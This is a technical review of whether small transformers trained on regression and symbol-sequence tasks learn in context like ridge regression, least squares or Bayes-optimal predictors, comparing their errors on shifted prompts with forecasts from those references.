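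Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They extend the idea to training, treating the network as a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors and revises it as training data accumulate. Such a learner can reasonably use ridge regression for a while even though the finite-task predictor fits the training data better. But if researchers can choose both the prior and the preference for simplicity after seeing the results, this account can fit almost any result. It therefore has to predict something further, such as when a network will switch from one reference to the other.

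### Ridge regression as a passing stage

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* reports that networks drift from ridge regression towards the finite-task predictor. The paper calls this drift "forgetting", and it persisted when the model size and the learning rate changed.

Carroll and colleagues call this pattern "transient ridge" and studied it in two-layer transformers, with the noise variance halved to 0.125. When networks were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the finite-task predictor. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended between the two references, and those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge regression until training stopped.

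They also checked whether they had imposed the two references on the data. All their lists share one task, so they recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts for that task throughout training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, without giving it either reference. The second component lined up with the difference between the finite-task predictor and ridge regression. Along this component, networks with intermediate lists first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it. However, the first two components cover only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out most of what changed during training.

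The boundary at a few hundred tasks is compatible with the earlier threshold of more than 16,000 because Carroll and colleagues classify networks by which reference they resemble when training ends, whereas Raventós and colleagues test which way extra training moves them. The two studies also use different networks and noise levels. Gibson and colleagues also found critical task counts for networks trained on Markov chains, whose internal mechanisms are easier to trace.

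Any claim that a network matches ridge regression should therefore state how long the network was trained. Distances measured at several checkpoints are much more informative than one distance at the end of training.

### Trading fit against complexity

If the finite-task predictor has the lower training loss, it is odd that networks approach ridge regression at all. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ samples, the cost of a solution is approximately

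$$n\ell+c\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $c$ its complexity. If the finite-task solution has the lower loss but the higher complexity, the learner prefers ridge regression as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{c_{\text{finite}}-c_{\text{ridge}}}{\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{finite}}}.$$

Suppose the complexities differ by 50. The preference then changes after about 55,000 samples if the loss gap is 0.01, and after about 670,000 if it is 0.001. More training tasks shrink the loss gap and make the finite-task solution more complex, and both effects delay the change.

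Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by estimating how fast the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed. The estimate grew with the number of training tasks and passed the value for ridge-like networks at about the number of tasks where the transient stage appeared, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks it stopped growing, which the explanation does not predict. They suggest that those networks may have only partly approximated the finite-task predictor. The formula also implies that every network should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but networks trained on many tasks never did, and they could not establish why. Possible reasons include too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference.

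Wurgaft and colleagues turn the same trade-off into a quantitative forecast. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the finite-task prediction and the ridge prediction. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of the finite-task predictor are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the finite-task predictor's training loss is. $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power $\beta$. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network's predictions.

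In linear regression, the fitted averages explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with enough examples and little noise both references are close to the right answer, so any average of them would fit well. The correlation of 0.99 between the modelled weights and the networks' measured relative distance from the two references is better evidence, because the weights were not fitted to that distance.

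Setting $\eta=0$ gives the time at which the network should switch:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage would quadruple the switching time. In a simpler task, predicting draws from an urn, the switching time did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. When the two predictors have nearly the same training loss, $N^*$ becomes too large to reach with any practical amount of training. A threshold in the number of tasks would then result from finite training.

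On this basis, Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks beyond the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both references, and faster towards the finite-task predictor. In a hypothetical example with ridge regression at $(0,0)$ and the finite-task predictor at $(1,0)$, a network moves from $(0.1,1)$ to $(0.4,0.2)$. Its distance from ridge regression falls from 1.00 to 0.45, but its relative distance rises from 0.33 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match with the finite-task predictor.

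Both groups' measurements can be right, since Raventós and colleagues reported the absolute distance from ridge regression. The groups disagree about what would happen with far longer training than either tried. At a constant learning rate, the networks' relative distance levelled off before they fully matched the finite-task predictor, which is evidence against the simplest version of the forecast. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau, but small changes to the schedule brought it back.

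The averaging formula also differs from ordinary Bayesian inference within a prompt because its weights depend on the training history and stay the same for every context. A Bayesian unsure whether a task came from the list or from the Gaussian would update those weights with each example. After fifteen examples from a new task far from all 64 listed vectors, the list would have practically no weight, and the prediction would be almost pure ridge regression. With fixed equal weights, half of the finite-task predictor's mistake would remain. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to prompts from listed tasks, where this difference is harder to see, and they leave its extension to new tasks for later work.

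### An exact theory for linear attention

Lu and colleagues calculate exactly how the number of training tasks affects a single linear-attention layer in the limit of high dimension $d$. In this limit, the context length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training prompts grows in proportion to $d^2$, as does the number of trainable weights. They measure memorisation as the network's error on new tasks minus its error on training tasks. This difference is zero for ridge regression, which does not use the training tasks.

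When contexts are long and prompts plentiful, the difference shrinks steadily until the number of tasks $M$ reaches $d$, and is zero beyond that. With little label noise, the difference as a fraction of the label variance is close to $1-M/d$. This is the average share of a new task vector's squared length that lies outside the span of the listed vectors, so a network trained on $d/2$ tasks fails to capture about half of a typical new task vector's squared length. With moderate context lengths, the difference falls roughly as $d/M$, still far faster than for the finite-task predictor.

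Experiments with small softmax transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions showed a similar transition at slightly fewer than $d$ tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition at $M=d$ persists when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and does not depend on the distribution of test tasks.

In eight dimensions this transition would come at eight tasks, more than a thousand times below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. The theory explains how many tasks a network needs in order to learn about every direction. It can't explain why a deep network would keep using ridge regression after that or later switch to the finite-task predictor, because a linear-attention layer cannot express the finite-task predictor.

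The length of training still matters in such a layer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the layer's training dynamics exactly for a fixed set of prompts. The error on new prompts rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Each training prompt in this model has its own task, so fewer tasks also means fewer prompts, and the rise in error may be ordinary overfitting.

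### The number of tasks or their distribution

The most recent reply, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), questions whether the number of tasks is what matters. It analyses kernel regression, which fits a combination of fixed functions, on the same problem. As training data accumulate, kernel regression learns polynomial terms of increasing degree. At first it predicts from the average training task. At degree three it learns a rule that also works for new tasks, and later terms adapt that rule to finer details of the list of training tasks. On this account, a model that generalises to new tasks has not finished fitting the finite-task predictor.

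For standard normal inputs and $k$ examples, the degree-three rule estimates the weights as $\sum_i y_ix_i/(k+d+1)$. This is the best single gradient step for noiseless labels, and it approaches ridge regression only when the context is much longer than the dimension. With 15 examples in eight dimensions and noise variance 0.25, its normalised error is about 0.38, compared with about 0.04 for ridge regression. Transformers that closely match ridge regression must therefore have learned considerably more than this rule.

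Turnbull and Simon tested the rest of the account on 12-layer transformers, with 256 tasks in eight dimensions. They adjusted the lists of tasks to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, then changed the fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian distribution. All the networks first approached ridge regression. Those trained on an ordinary random list then began to memorise it. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation. With the fourth cumulant at zero, the network stayed near ridge regression until the end of the run.

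An explanation based only on loss and list size does not easily account for this result. The lists were equally long and their finite-task predictors had similar losses, so the formula for $N^*$ would give them similar switching times. The result also suggests that longer random lists help because their statistics are closer to those of the Gaussian they were drawn from. The experiment covers a single list length, and the network with the most Gaussian list might still have memorised it eventually. But 256 tasks were enough to keep a transformer near ridge regression throughout training, so a threshold measured on random lists may not apply to lists chosen in another way.

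## Testing with prompts on which the references disagree

On ordinary prompts, least squares, lightly penalised ridge regression and a network that only resembles them can give nearly the same predictions. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the prompt in a way that affects each reference differently, then checking which reference's predictions change in the same way as the network's.

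### How each reference must react

Many of these reactions follow from the formulas. Least squares and ridge regression use the context only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which are sums over the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. If a rotation $Q$ turns every input $x$, including the query, into $Qx$ while the labels stay the same, the estimate becomes $Q\hat w$. The prediction doesn't change, because $(Q\hat w)^\top(Qx_\star)=\hat w^\top x_\star$. Both rules are also linear in the labels, so doubling the labels doubles the prediction.

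One-pass gradient descent takes the examples one at a time and corrects its estimate after each:

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,(y_i-w^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

Here the order does matter. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting estimate of zero, using input $(1,0)$ with label 1 and then input $(1,1)$ with label 2 gives the estimate $(1.25, 0.75)$. The reverse order gives $(1,1)$. For the query $(1,0)$, the predictions are 1.25 and 1.

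| Change to the prompt | Least squares | Ridge, fixed λ | One gradient step from zero | One pass, example by example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the examples | Same | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Multiply the labels by α | Multiplied by α | Multiplied by α | Multiplied by α | Multiplied by α |
| Rotate all inputs | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all inputs by c, keep the labels | Same | As if λ were λ/c² | Multiplied by c² | As if η were c²η |

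Of the changes in the table, only rescaling the inputs separates least squares, ridge regression and a single gradient step. The other changes help distinguish other algorithms. For example, the finite-task Bayes predictor is unaffected by the order of the examples, but it fails the rotation and label tests because its list of tasks does not rotate or scale with the prompt.

### Reordering the examples

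A causal transformer is not built to ignore the order of its examples because each example can attend only to those before it, as *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) notes. Many transformers also add position encodings, which mark each vector with its place in the sequence. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* leaves them out by default, though the causal design still gives the network some information about position. Networks trained on up to 40 examples did much better on longer contexts without the encodings than with them, and about equally well at the trained lengths.

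In a matched test, the excess risk limits how much the order of the examples can affect the prediction. Shuffling a prompt's examples gives an equally likely prompt with the same Bayes-optimal prediction. The excess risk is therefore the squared difference between the network's order-averaged prediction and the Bayes-optimal one, plus the variance of the network's predictions across orders. The 20-dimensional network of Garg and colleagues has a normalised error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, so its normalised variance across orders is at most 0.0006. An order test is more informative for shallow networks, whose excess risk is large enough to allow a large effect.

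Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, turn the idea into a formal test. If a model's predictions equal those of some algorithm on every prompt, reordering the examples must change both by the same amount. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect. Shen et al. measured how much the output probabilities of the language model LLaMa-7B varied across ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. The probabilities varied considerably more than when they fine-tuned the model on the same examples, even with methods that are sensitive to order.

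This is good evidence against exact equivalence between in-context learning and fine-tuning in that model. It is less relevant to small regression networks, which researchers train on tasks where order carries no information. The criterion is also strict, since a network that performed batch gradient descent with small, order-dependent errors would fail it.

### Shifted prompts for a network trained on Gaussian data

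Garg and colleagues tested their network on several kinds of prompts it had not trained on. The table gives the network's normalised squared errors. Least squares has zero error in every case listed.

| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Query repeats a context input | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
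| Context inputs in one orthant | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Weights multiplied by 3 | – | – | 0.028 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | – | – | 0.30 |

Reusing a context input as the query is an effective test when there are few examples. Minimum-norm least squares fits every context example exactly, so it returns the label already in the prompt. A single gradient step does not, and with ten examples and the step size that is best for ordinary prompts, its expected normalised error is about 0.24, compared with 0.001 for the network. When the query was orthogonal to every context input, the network correctly predicted roughly zero, but this doesn't favour least squares over ridge regression or a gradient step, since all three predict exactly zero.

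In the subspace test, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, however many examples the prompt contains. The network's low error shows that it can handle linearly dependent inputs, which almost never occur in training prompts with up to 20 examples.

An orthant is the set of inputs with one fixed pattern of signs. When all the context inputs are in one orthant and the query is usually in another, a method that copies the labels of nearby examples does badly. Garg and colleagues describe the network as unaffected, though its error is three times the ordinary error after 20 examples and nearly seven times after 40. Poor conditioning may be the reason. The mean square of inputs from a single orthant is about 36 times as large along the orthant's diagonal as in any perpendicular direction, so the examples determine some combinations of weights much less firmly than others.

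A more severe version of this test used inputs whose variance along the strongest direction was 400 times that along the weakest. The network matched least squares with up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off while that of least squares kept falling. The Bayes-optimal predictor does not explain this plateau, because its formula doesn't depend on the input distribution. Stopping gradient descent early would leave a similar error, but other approximate methods might too. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues, discussed in a later section, describes exactly how such shifts affect a single layer of linear attention.

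The network is also much more sensitive to the size of the inputs than to the size of the weights. Tripling either one triples the labels, and least squares handles both cases equally well. The network's error, however, is 20 times as large when the inputs are tripled as when the weights are, so larger labels can't be the whole explanation. The difference is even bigger when they are divided by three, with an error of 0.30 for the inputs and 0.0012 for the weights.

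Larger networks usually had much lower errors on the skewed and orthant prompts, even where their errors on ordinary prompts hardly differed. Shifted tests can therefore reveal differences between networks that a matched test misses.

Label noise separates least squares from ridge regression. Garg and colleagues took a network trained without noise and tested it on labels with noise of variance 1, for which ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ is optimal. The network's error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples, where both showed the same kind of peak. *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports the opposite experiment, in which a network trained on noisy labels was tested on clean ones. It performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and a network trained on clean labels. In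 both experiments, the network kept making predictions suited to the noise level it was trained on. These results fit much better with the claim that a network is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution than with the claim that it has learned one fixed regression method.

### Searching for disagreement

Experimenters can also search for prompts on which the references disagree. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) alters the context inputs to push a predictor towards a chosen wrong answer, then gives the altered prompt to other predictors. If a transformer computed least squares, an attack designed against either the transformer or least squares should work equally well on the other.

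Under attacks designed against least squares, some transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares, but others did not. Attacks designed against transformers produced much larger disagreements, which grew as the answer the attacker chose moved further outside the training distribution. The transformers therefore have weaknesses that least squares lacks. Because these attacks are found by searching for bad cases, they don't show how often such prompts would occur by chance.

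### Very small errors

When the labels have no noise and the context determines the weights, more gradient steps keep reducing the squared error until rounding stops it at around $10^{-14}$ in single precision. An experimenter can therefore test whether a network's error also keeps falling as it gets deeper.

*Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues) reports in its abstract that the transformers' error levels off at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above gradient descent's. The group's fuller paper, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), reports lower error for deeper networks. On problems with 20 examples and five unknown weights, the deepest networks reached an error of about $10^{-8}$, still almost a million times gradient descent's.

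At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than gradient descent reduces it with each step, but it was nearly the same at 32 and 64 layers. If each layer carried out one gradient step and 32 steps reduced the error to $10^{-8}$ of its starting value, 64 steps would be enough to reach the rounding limit. The plateau is therefore strong evidence against each layer carrying out one accurate gradient step.

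A mismatch with a known algorithm's output is weaker evidence against an imprecise version of that algorithm than against an exact one. Someone who rounds every intermediate result to three digits can still be doing long division. Liu and colleagues found that transformers have particular trouble with precise multiplication, which gradient descent needs. Transformers with two layers could copy values or apply a linear map with an error of $10^{-8}$, but those with eight layers only reached an error of $10^{-6}$ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also proved that a single softmax attention layer with one head can't square its inputs exactly.

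Training also limits accuracy. The paper studies other architectures that can express gradient descent precisely, but after standard training their error was still about $10^{-5}$. With a training procedure that reduced the randomness in the weight updates, a network learned a single gradient step so accurately that applying the network repeatedly brought the error down to about $10^{-13}$.

Errors this small hardly matter for predicting noisy data. But a transformer that is precise on ordinary prompts can quickly lose that precision on shifted ones. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the hidden weights, and with them the labels, by ten, a 12-layer transformer's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. The larger scale alone would account for a factor of only 100.

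### Coefficients beyond the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found a similar failure on straight lines, $a+bx$, which two examples without noise are enough to determine. In training, the inputs and both coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network has 12 layers and the same design as Garg and colleagues' network.

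The transformer's squared error was 0.000009 on prompts with coefficients from the training range, 0.62 when the range was three times as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Least squares stays exact on all three. Squared error naturally increases somewhat as the labels grow, but even divided by the mean square of the labels, the transformer's error rose from 0.00002 on the training range to 0.65 on the widest.

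Part of the explanation is a theorem about the network's design. Before the last step, a final normalisation rescales the internal vector, which has $m$ components, to a length of at most $\sqrt m$. It then multiplies the components by learned factors $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. The length of the result can't exceed

$$\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt m+\lVert\beta\rVert .$$

A linear map turns this normalised vector into the prediction, so the prediction stays within a fixed bound whatever the prompt contains. The same holds for any network that computes its prediction this way. No such network can match least squares on all inputs, because least-squares predictions are unbounded.

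Removing this bound did not restore generalisation. Naim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical network without the final normalisation. It was just as accurate on ordinary prompts, but its error was 0.63 at three times the training range and 36 at ten times. When they multiplied all labels in a prompt by a constant, the predictions of both networks grew more slowly than the labels. Attention concentrated on very few examples when the query was far outside the training range, but flattening the attention weights did not help.

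These results refute the claim that the network computes least squares on all inputs. They do not refute the claim that it is Bayes-optimal for its training prior, because that prior gives zero probability to any coefficient beyond ±1. With exactly noiseless labels, Bayes' rule has no answer when every line the prior allows is impossible. If one assumes a tiny amount of noise instead, the predictor chooses the allowed line closest to the data. For long contexts this amounts to cutting each coefficient off at ±1, and if the test range is $s$ times as wide as the training range, the expected squared error is

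$$\frac{4(s-1)^3}{9s}.$$

Naim and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their published errors allow it:

| Test range relative to training | Network | Small-noise Bayes predictor for the training range | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 10 | 27 | 32 | 44 |

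The Bayes predictor for the training range also fails the label-scaling test, and its error rises just as abruptly, from zero inside the training range to a large value outside it. Neither result is therefore evidence that the network falls short of Bayesian prediction. However, the network's error at twice the training range is only about a fifth of the predictor's, so the network isn't identical to this predictor and must extrapolate a little beyond ±1.

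In another experiment that fits this interpretation, networks trained on wider ranges of inputs and coefficients remained accurate over wider ranges. Training between −5 and 5 reduced the error at five times the original range from 4.3 to 0.03, but the error at ten times the original range was still 1.6. The error on the original range rose to 0.01. Training between −100 and 100 produced errors in the thousands even on coefficients well inside that range. No prior explains these errors, which reflect a failure of training.

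### Directions absent from training

Hill and colleagues changed the direction of the data but not its scale. Their prompts contained up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. In one experiment, all training inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, while the weight vectors could point in any direction. The network was accurate on new prompts from that subspace, but did badly when the inputs came from the perpendicular 10-dimensional subspace or from the full space.

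This is in effect a rotation test, because a rotation can carry the training subspace onto the perpendicular one. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient steps from zero would all give the same predictions before and after the rotation. The network's error rises sharply, so it can't be computing any of them on all inputs. Hill and colleagues also checked whether it was doing least squares on only the part of each input that lies in the training subspace, but its errors didn't match that rule either.

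They also argue that the network doesn't compute least squares even on ordinary prompts, because with enough examples its error is several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. This shows that the network isn't exactly equivalent to least squares, but it doesn't contradict the earlier comparisons, which found small but nonzero differences between their predictions.

A separate experiment restricted the training weights to a 10-dimensional subspace, left the inputs unrestricted, and produced very similar results. But the two experiments test the Bayesian claim differently, which the paper does not mention.

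With restricted weights, the training prior rules out every task vector outside the subspace. The Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior would still fit a vector inside the subspace even if the true vector were perpendicular to it. Again assuming a tiny amount of noise, its expected squared error after 40 examples would then be 13.4, compared with 10 for always predicting zero, while least squares would be exact. A network that failed on these prompts could still be Bayes-optimal for its training prior.

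With restricted inputs, the prior doesn't explain the failure, because it allows every weight vector and so the posterior mean is minimum-norm least squares, which works in any subspace. But the training loss only measures predictions on inputs that occur in training, so a predictor that equals least squares in the training subspace and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere also has the lowest possible loss. Under plain gradient descent, the first linear map would also keep its random starting values in almost all of the unseen directions, so inputs along those directions would reach the later layers as vectors those layers were never trained to use.

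Naim and colleagues report a one-dimensional case of the same problem. They trained a network on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply, although the inputs were no larger in magnitude and two examples still determined the line. Here too, the network could have minimised its training loss perfectly and still made these errors, because no training prompt contained a negative input.

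## Predicting the network's errors in advance from the Bayesian reference

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a network's training prior makes mistakes when the data break that prior's assumptions. An experimenter can calculate these mistakes before testing the network, then check whether the network makes the same ones. This test is stricter than one on data that match the prior, where the reference makes no avoidable errors for the network to reproduce.

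Sequences of symbols suit this approach because the network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. If a predictor gives the symbol that comes next a probability of 1/2, its log loss is one bit, and if it gives a probability of 1/4, its loss is two bits. Regret is a predictor's expected loss minus that of a predictor that is given the source's hidden parameters.

Networks do very well on this scale in matched tests. Agarwal and colleagues tested a transformer on hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. The average KL divergence between the transformer's predictions and the exact ones was only 0.00016 bits.

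### Two priors for a coin

Suppose a coin has shown $k$ ones in $n$ flips. If every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the Bayes-optimal probability of a one on the next flip is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If the bias can only be 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, each one multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each zero divides them by four. The forecast is then

$$0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+4^{\,n-2k}}.$$

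| Flips so far | Uniform prior | Two-point prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 one in 1 flip | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 4 ones in 10 | 0.417 | 0.235 |
| 10 ones in 10 | 0.917 | 0.800 |
| 40 ones in 100 | 0.402 | 0.200 |

Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer transformer on each prior and tested both on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the two-point network lost 2.293 bits less than the uniform one. The two exact predictors differ by 2.290 bits on the same sequences, and both figures have a standard error of 0.015. The gap arises because uncertainty about the bias adds at most one bit of loss in total when only two biases are possible, but adds a little more loss on each flip when every bias is allowed.

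A coin with bias 0.4 breaks the two-point prior's assumption. The two-point predictor becomes certain that the bias is 0.2, and its regret approaches

$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.151\text{ bits per flip},$$

however many flips it observes. The two-point network's regret after 256 flips was 0.130 bits. It therefore made most of the predicted error, but not all of it. The uniform network matched its own reference, with a regret of 0.003 bits.

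In another test, the bias was 0.2 for 128 flips and 0.8 from then on. After the first 128 flips, zeros outnumber ones by about 77. That lead then shrinks by about 0.6 per flip, so the two-point predictor takes roughly another 128 flips to switch its prediction, and until then it loses about 1.2 bits on each flip. The two-point network was also slow to adapt, but its regret differed from the prediction by up to 0.17 bits. The uniform network stayed within 0.009 bits of its reference in every coin test of this kind.

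The difference probably comes from the training data, as with regression networks tested outside their training range. Biases of 0.2 and 0.8 almost never produce a long sequence with 40% or 50% ones, while biases drawn uniformly produce every proportion.

### Markov chains that break the training assumptions

Feder and Urbanke's main tests use Markov chains with 64 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair $(U,V)$. $U$ and $V$ each have eight possible values, and each follows its own chain. The table that assigns symbols to pairs stays the same across sequences, but every sequence gets new transition probabilities. A setting from 1 to 8, here called the concentration, controls how strongly these probabilities favour a few values.

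In the first test they shuffled the 64 labels without telling either predictor. The two parts, read with the old table, now depend on each other, but the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior can still only fit two separate chains. With primes marking the next values, its regret approaches

$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits that remains once the values after the bar are known. Suppose, for instance, that both parts are single bits, the new $U$ copies the old $V$, and the new $V$ is a fair coin flip. The pair then has one bit of uncertainty per step. A predictor that tracks each part separately has two, so it loses one bit per step forever.

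For chains with concentration 4, the formula gives 2.237 bits, and the two-layer network's regret after 1,024 symbols was 2.309 bits. Most of the difference arises because the formula gives the limit for infinitely long sequences. The Bayesian predictor's regret on the same sequences was 2.299 bits, only 0.010 bits below the network's. After only 32 symbols, the two-layer network's regret was 0.21 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and for four-layer networks this gap was 0.06 bits.

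The second test replaced the transition probabilities of one part or both parts after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor is designed for fixed probabilities, so it keeps mixing old evidence with new. Its regret is the sum of the regrets on the two parts, so two changes must add exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 symbols, one change had added 0.173 bits to the network's regret, which predicts an increase of 0.345 bits for two changes. The measured increase was 0.350 bits.

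This prediction is a fairly weak test of the Bayesian account, because the 0.345 is twice the network's own added regret for one change. Any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would pass. The size of the error is a better test, and it also matches closely, since two changes added 0.355 bits to the Bayesian predictor's regret.

### Unseen symbols and copying

The other two tests stay within the training family and examine when particular evidence is useful. In a second type of source, all 64 symbols share a popularity ranking, and each symbol's transition probabilities are a distorted version of it. When a symbol first appears, no transitions from it have been observed, but transitions from other symbols still give information about the ranking.

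At concentration 1, after 64 symbols, the Bayesian predictor saves 0.799 bits over a uniform guess in this situation, and an eight-layer network saved 0.793. In a control source with no shared ranking, other symbols' transitions don't help, so the Bayesian predictor guesses uniformly. A network trained on that source did almost exactly the same. A rule based on how often each symbol has appeared would have lost 0.34 bits by fitting a pattern that didn't exist.

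When a symbol recurs in a sequence, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps only if the order of the symbols carries information. To measure the benefit in the copying test, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordered sequences and another on shuffled ones, then compared their losses on the same ordered sequences. At concentration 3, after 64 symbols, using order lowered the loss by 0.263 bits for the network and 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor.

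At concentration 0 the symbols are independent, so looking for order can only make predictions worse. The networks showed this effect, but it was about twice as large as predicted. After 32 symbols, their excess loss was 0.067 and 0.061 bits in two training runs, compared with the predicted 0.031.

### A structure that small networks miss

These forecasts assume that the network has learned the training family, but the Bayesian reference doesn't show how large a network that takes. The problem is harder in Feder and Urbanke's sequences with a hidden code, where every sequence has its own table assigning symbols to pairs. With 16 symbols and pairs of sizes 2 and 8, the Bayesian predictor sums over about 259 million essentially different tables.

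| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 symbols, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | – | 0.038 | – |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | – |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

With the smaller training set, the two-layer networks did not beat the reference that ignores the pairs. Four times as much training barely helped. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum, although after 256 symbols their regret was still more than 0.02 bits above the optimal regret.

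Over the whole sequence, the Bayesian predictor loses 27.5 bits more than it would if it knew the table, close to the 28 bits needed to pick one table out of 259 million. The eight-layer networks lost about 9 bits more than the Bayesian predictor, and the two-layer networks with less training lost over 100 more.

### A limit on prompting

The Bayesian reference can also be used to predict what a prompt can achieve. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a predictor trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. After a prefix of $n$ flips with $k$ ones, the posterior over the bias $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, which has a single peak. A long enough prefix can move that peak to 0.2 and make it narrow, but no prefix can create two peaks. A prefix should therefore be able to adapt the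 predictor to a coin with bias 0.2, but not to a coin equally likely to have bias 0.2 or 0.8.

Six real flips are too few to make the peak narrow, and even the best six-flip prefix did not make the network optimal for the single coin. Genewein and colleagues then replaced the flips with six vectors of freely adjustable numbers, which made a one-layer transformer optimal for the single coin but not for the two-coin mixture. Using 25 vectors did not make it optimal for the mixture either, but retraining the network's weights on the mixture did.

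The theory covers only prefixes made of real flips, so it doesn't strictly predict that the adjustable vectors would fail. Such vectors also brought an untrained transformer close to the optimum on the two-coin mixture, so they can evidently change a network's behaviour in ways that no evidence about a coin could. Their failure is therefore a weaker test of the Bayesian account than the coin and Markov-chain forecasts.

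### Why a shared error is stronger evidence

Good predictors make similar predictions where they succeed, as ridge regression and least squares do on long contexts, so their errors distinguish them better. On the coin with bias 0.4, a forecast equal to the fraction of ones so far ends up with almost no regret per flip, while a predictor limited to biases of 0.2 and 0.8 keeps losing 0.151 bits per flip. A large, avoidable error that a network keeps making therefore reveals more about its assumptions than a correct prediction does.

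Since equal losses don't guarantee equal forecasts, Feder and Urbanke also compared the forecasts directly. In the tests with shuffled labels and changed chains, the KL divergence between the Bayesian forecast and the two-layer network's forecast was below 0.005 bits after 1,024 symbols, so the network was making nearly the same wrong forecasts as the Bayesian reference.

Most of these forecasts could have been made in advance, because the training prior and the test source determine them without any fitting to the network. For one test on ordinary sequences, Feder and Urbanke saved all the Bayesian forecasts before running the network, then compared how many symbols the network and the Bayesian predictor needed to reach a given regret. Both needed the same number in six of the twelve comparisons. In the other six, the network needed about a fifth more, which was one step on the grid of lengths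 tested.

By contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to the outputs of some of their networks, then forecast how others would behave. Their forecasts also held for training lengths and task counts left out of the fit, which is good evidence. But in the urn task, the last two networks to switch from the general predictor to the finite-task one did so later than predicted.

All of this evidence concerns only the input-output function, because every score is calculated from the network's outputs. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior.

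### Reading off the prior a network acts on

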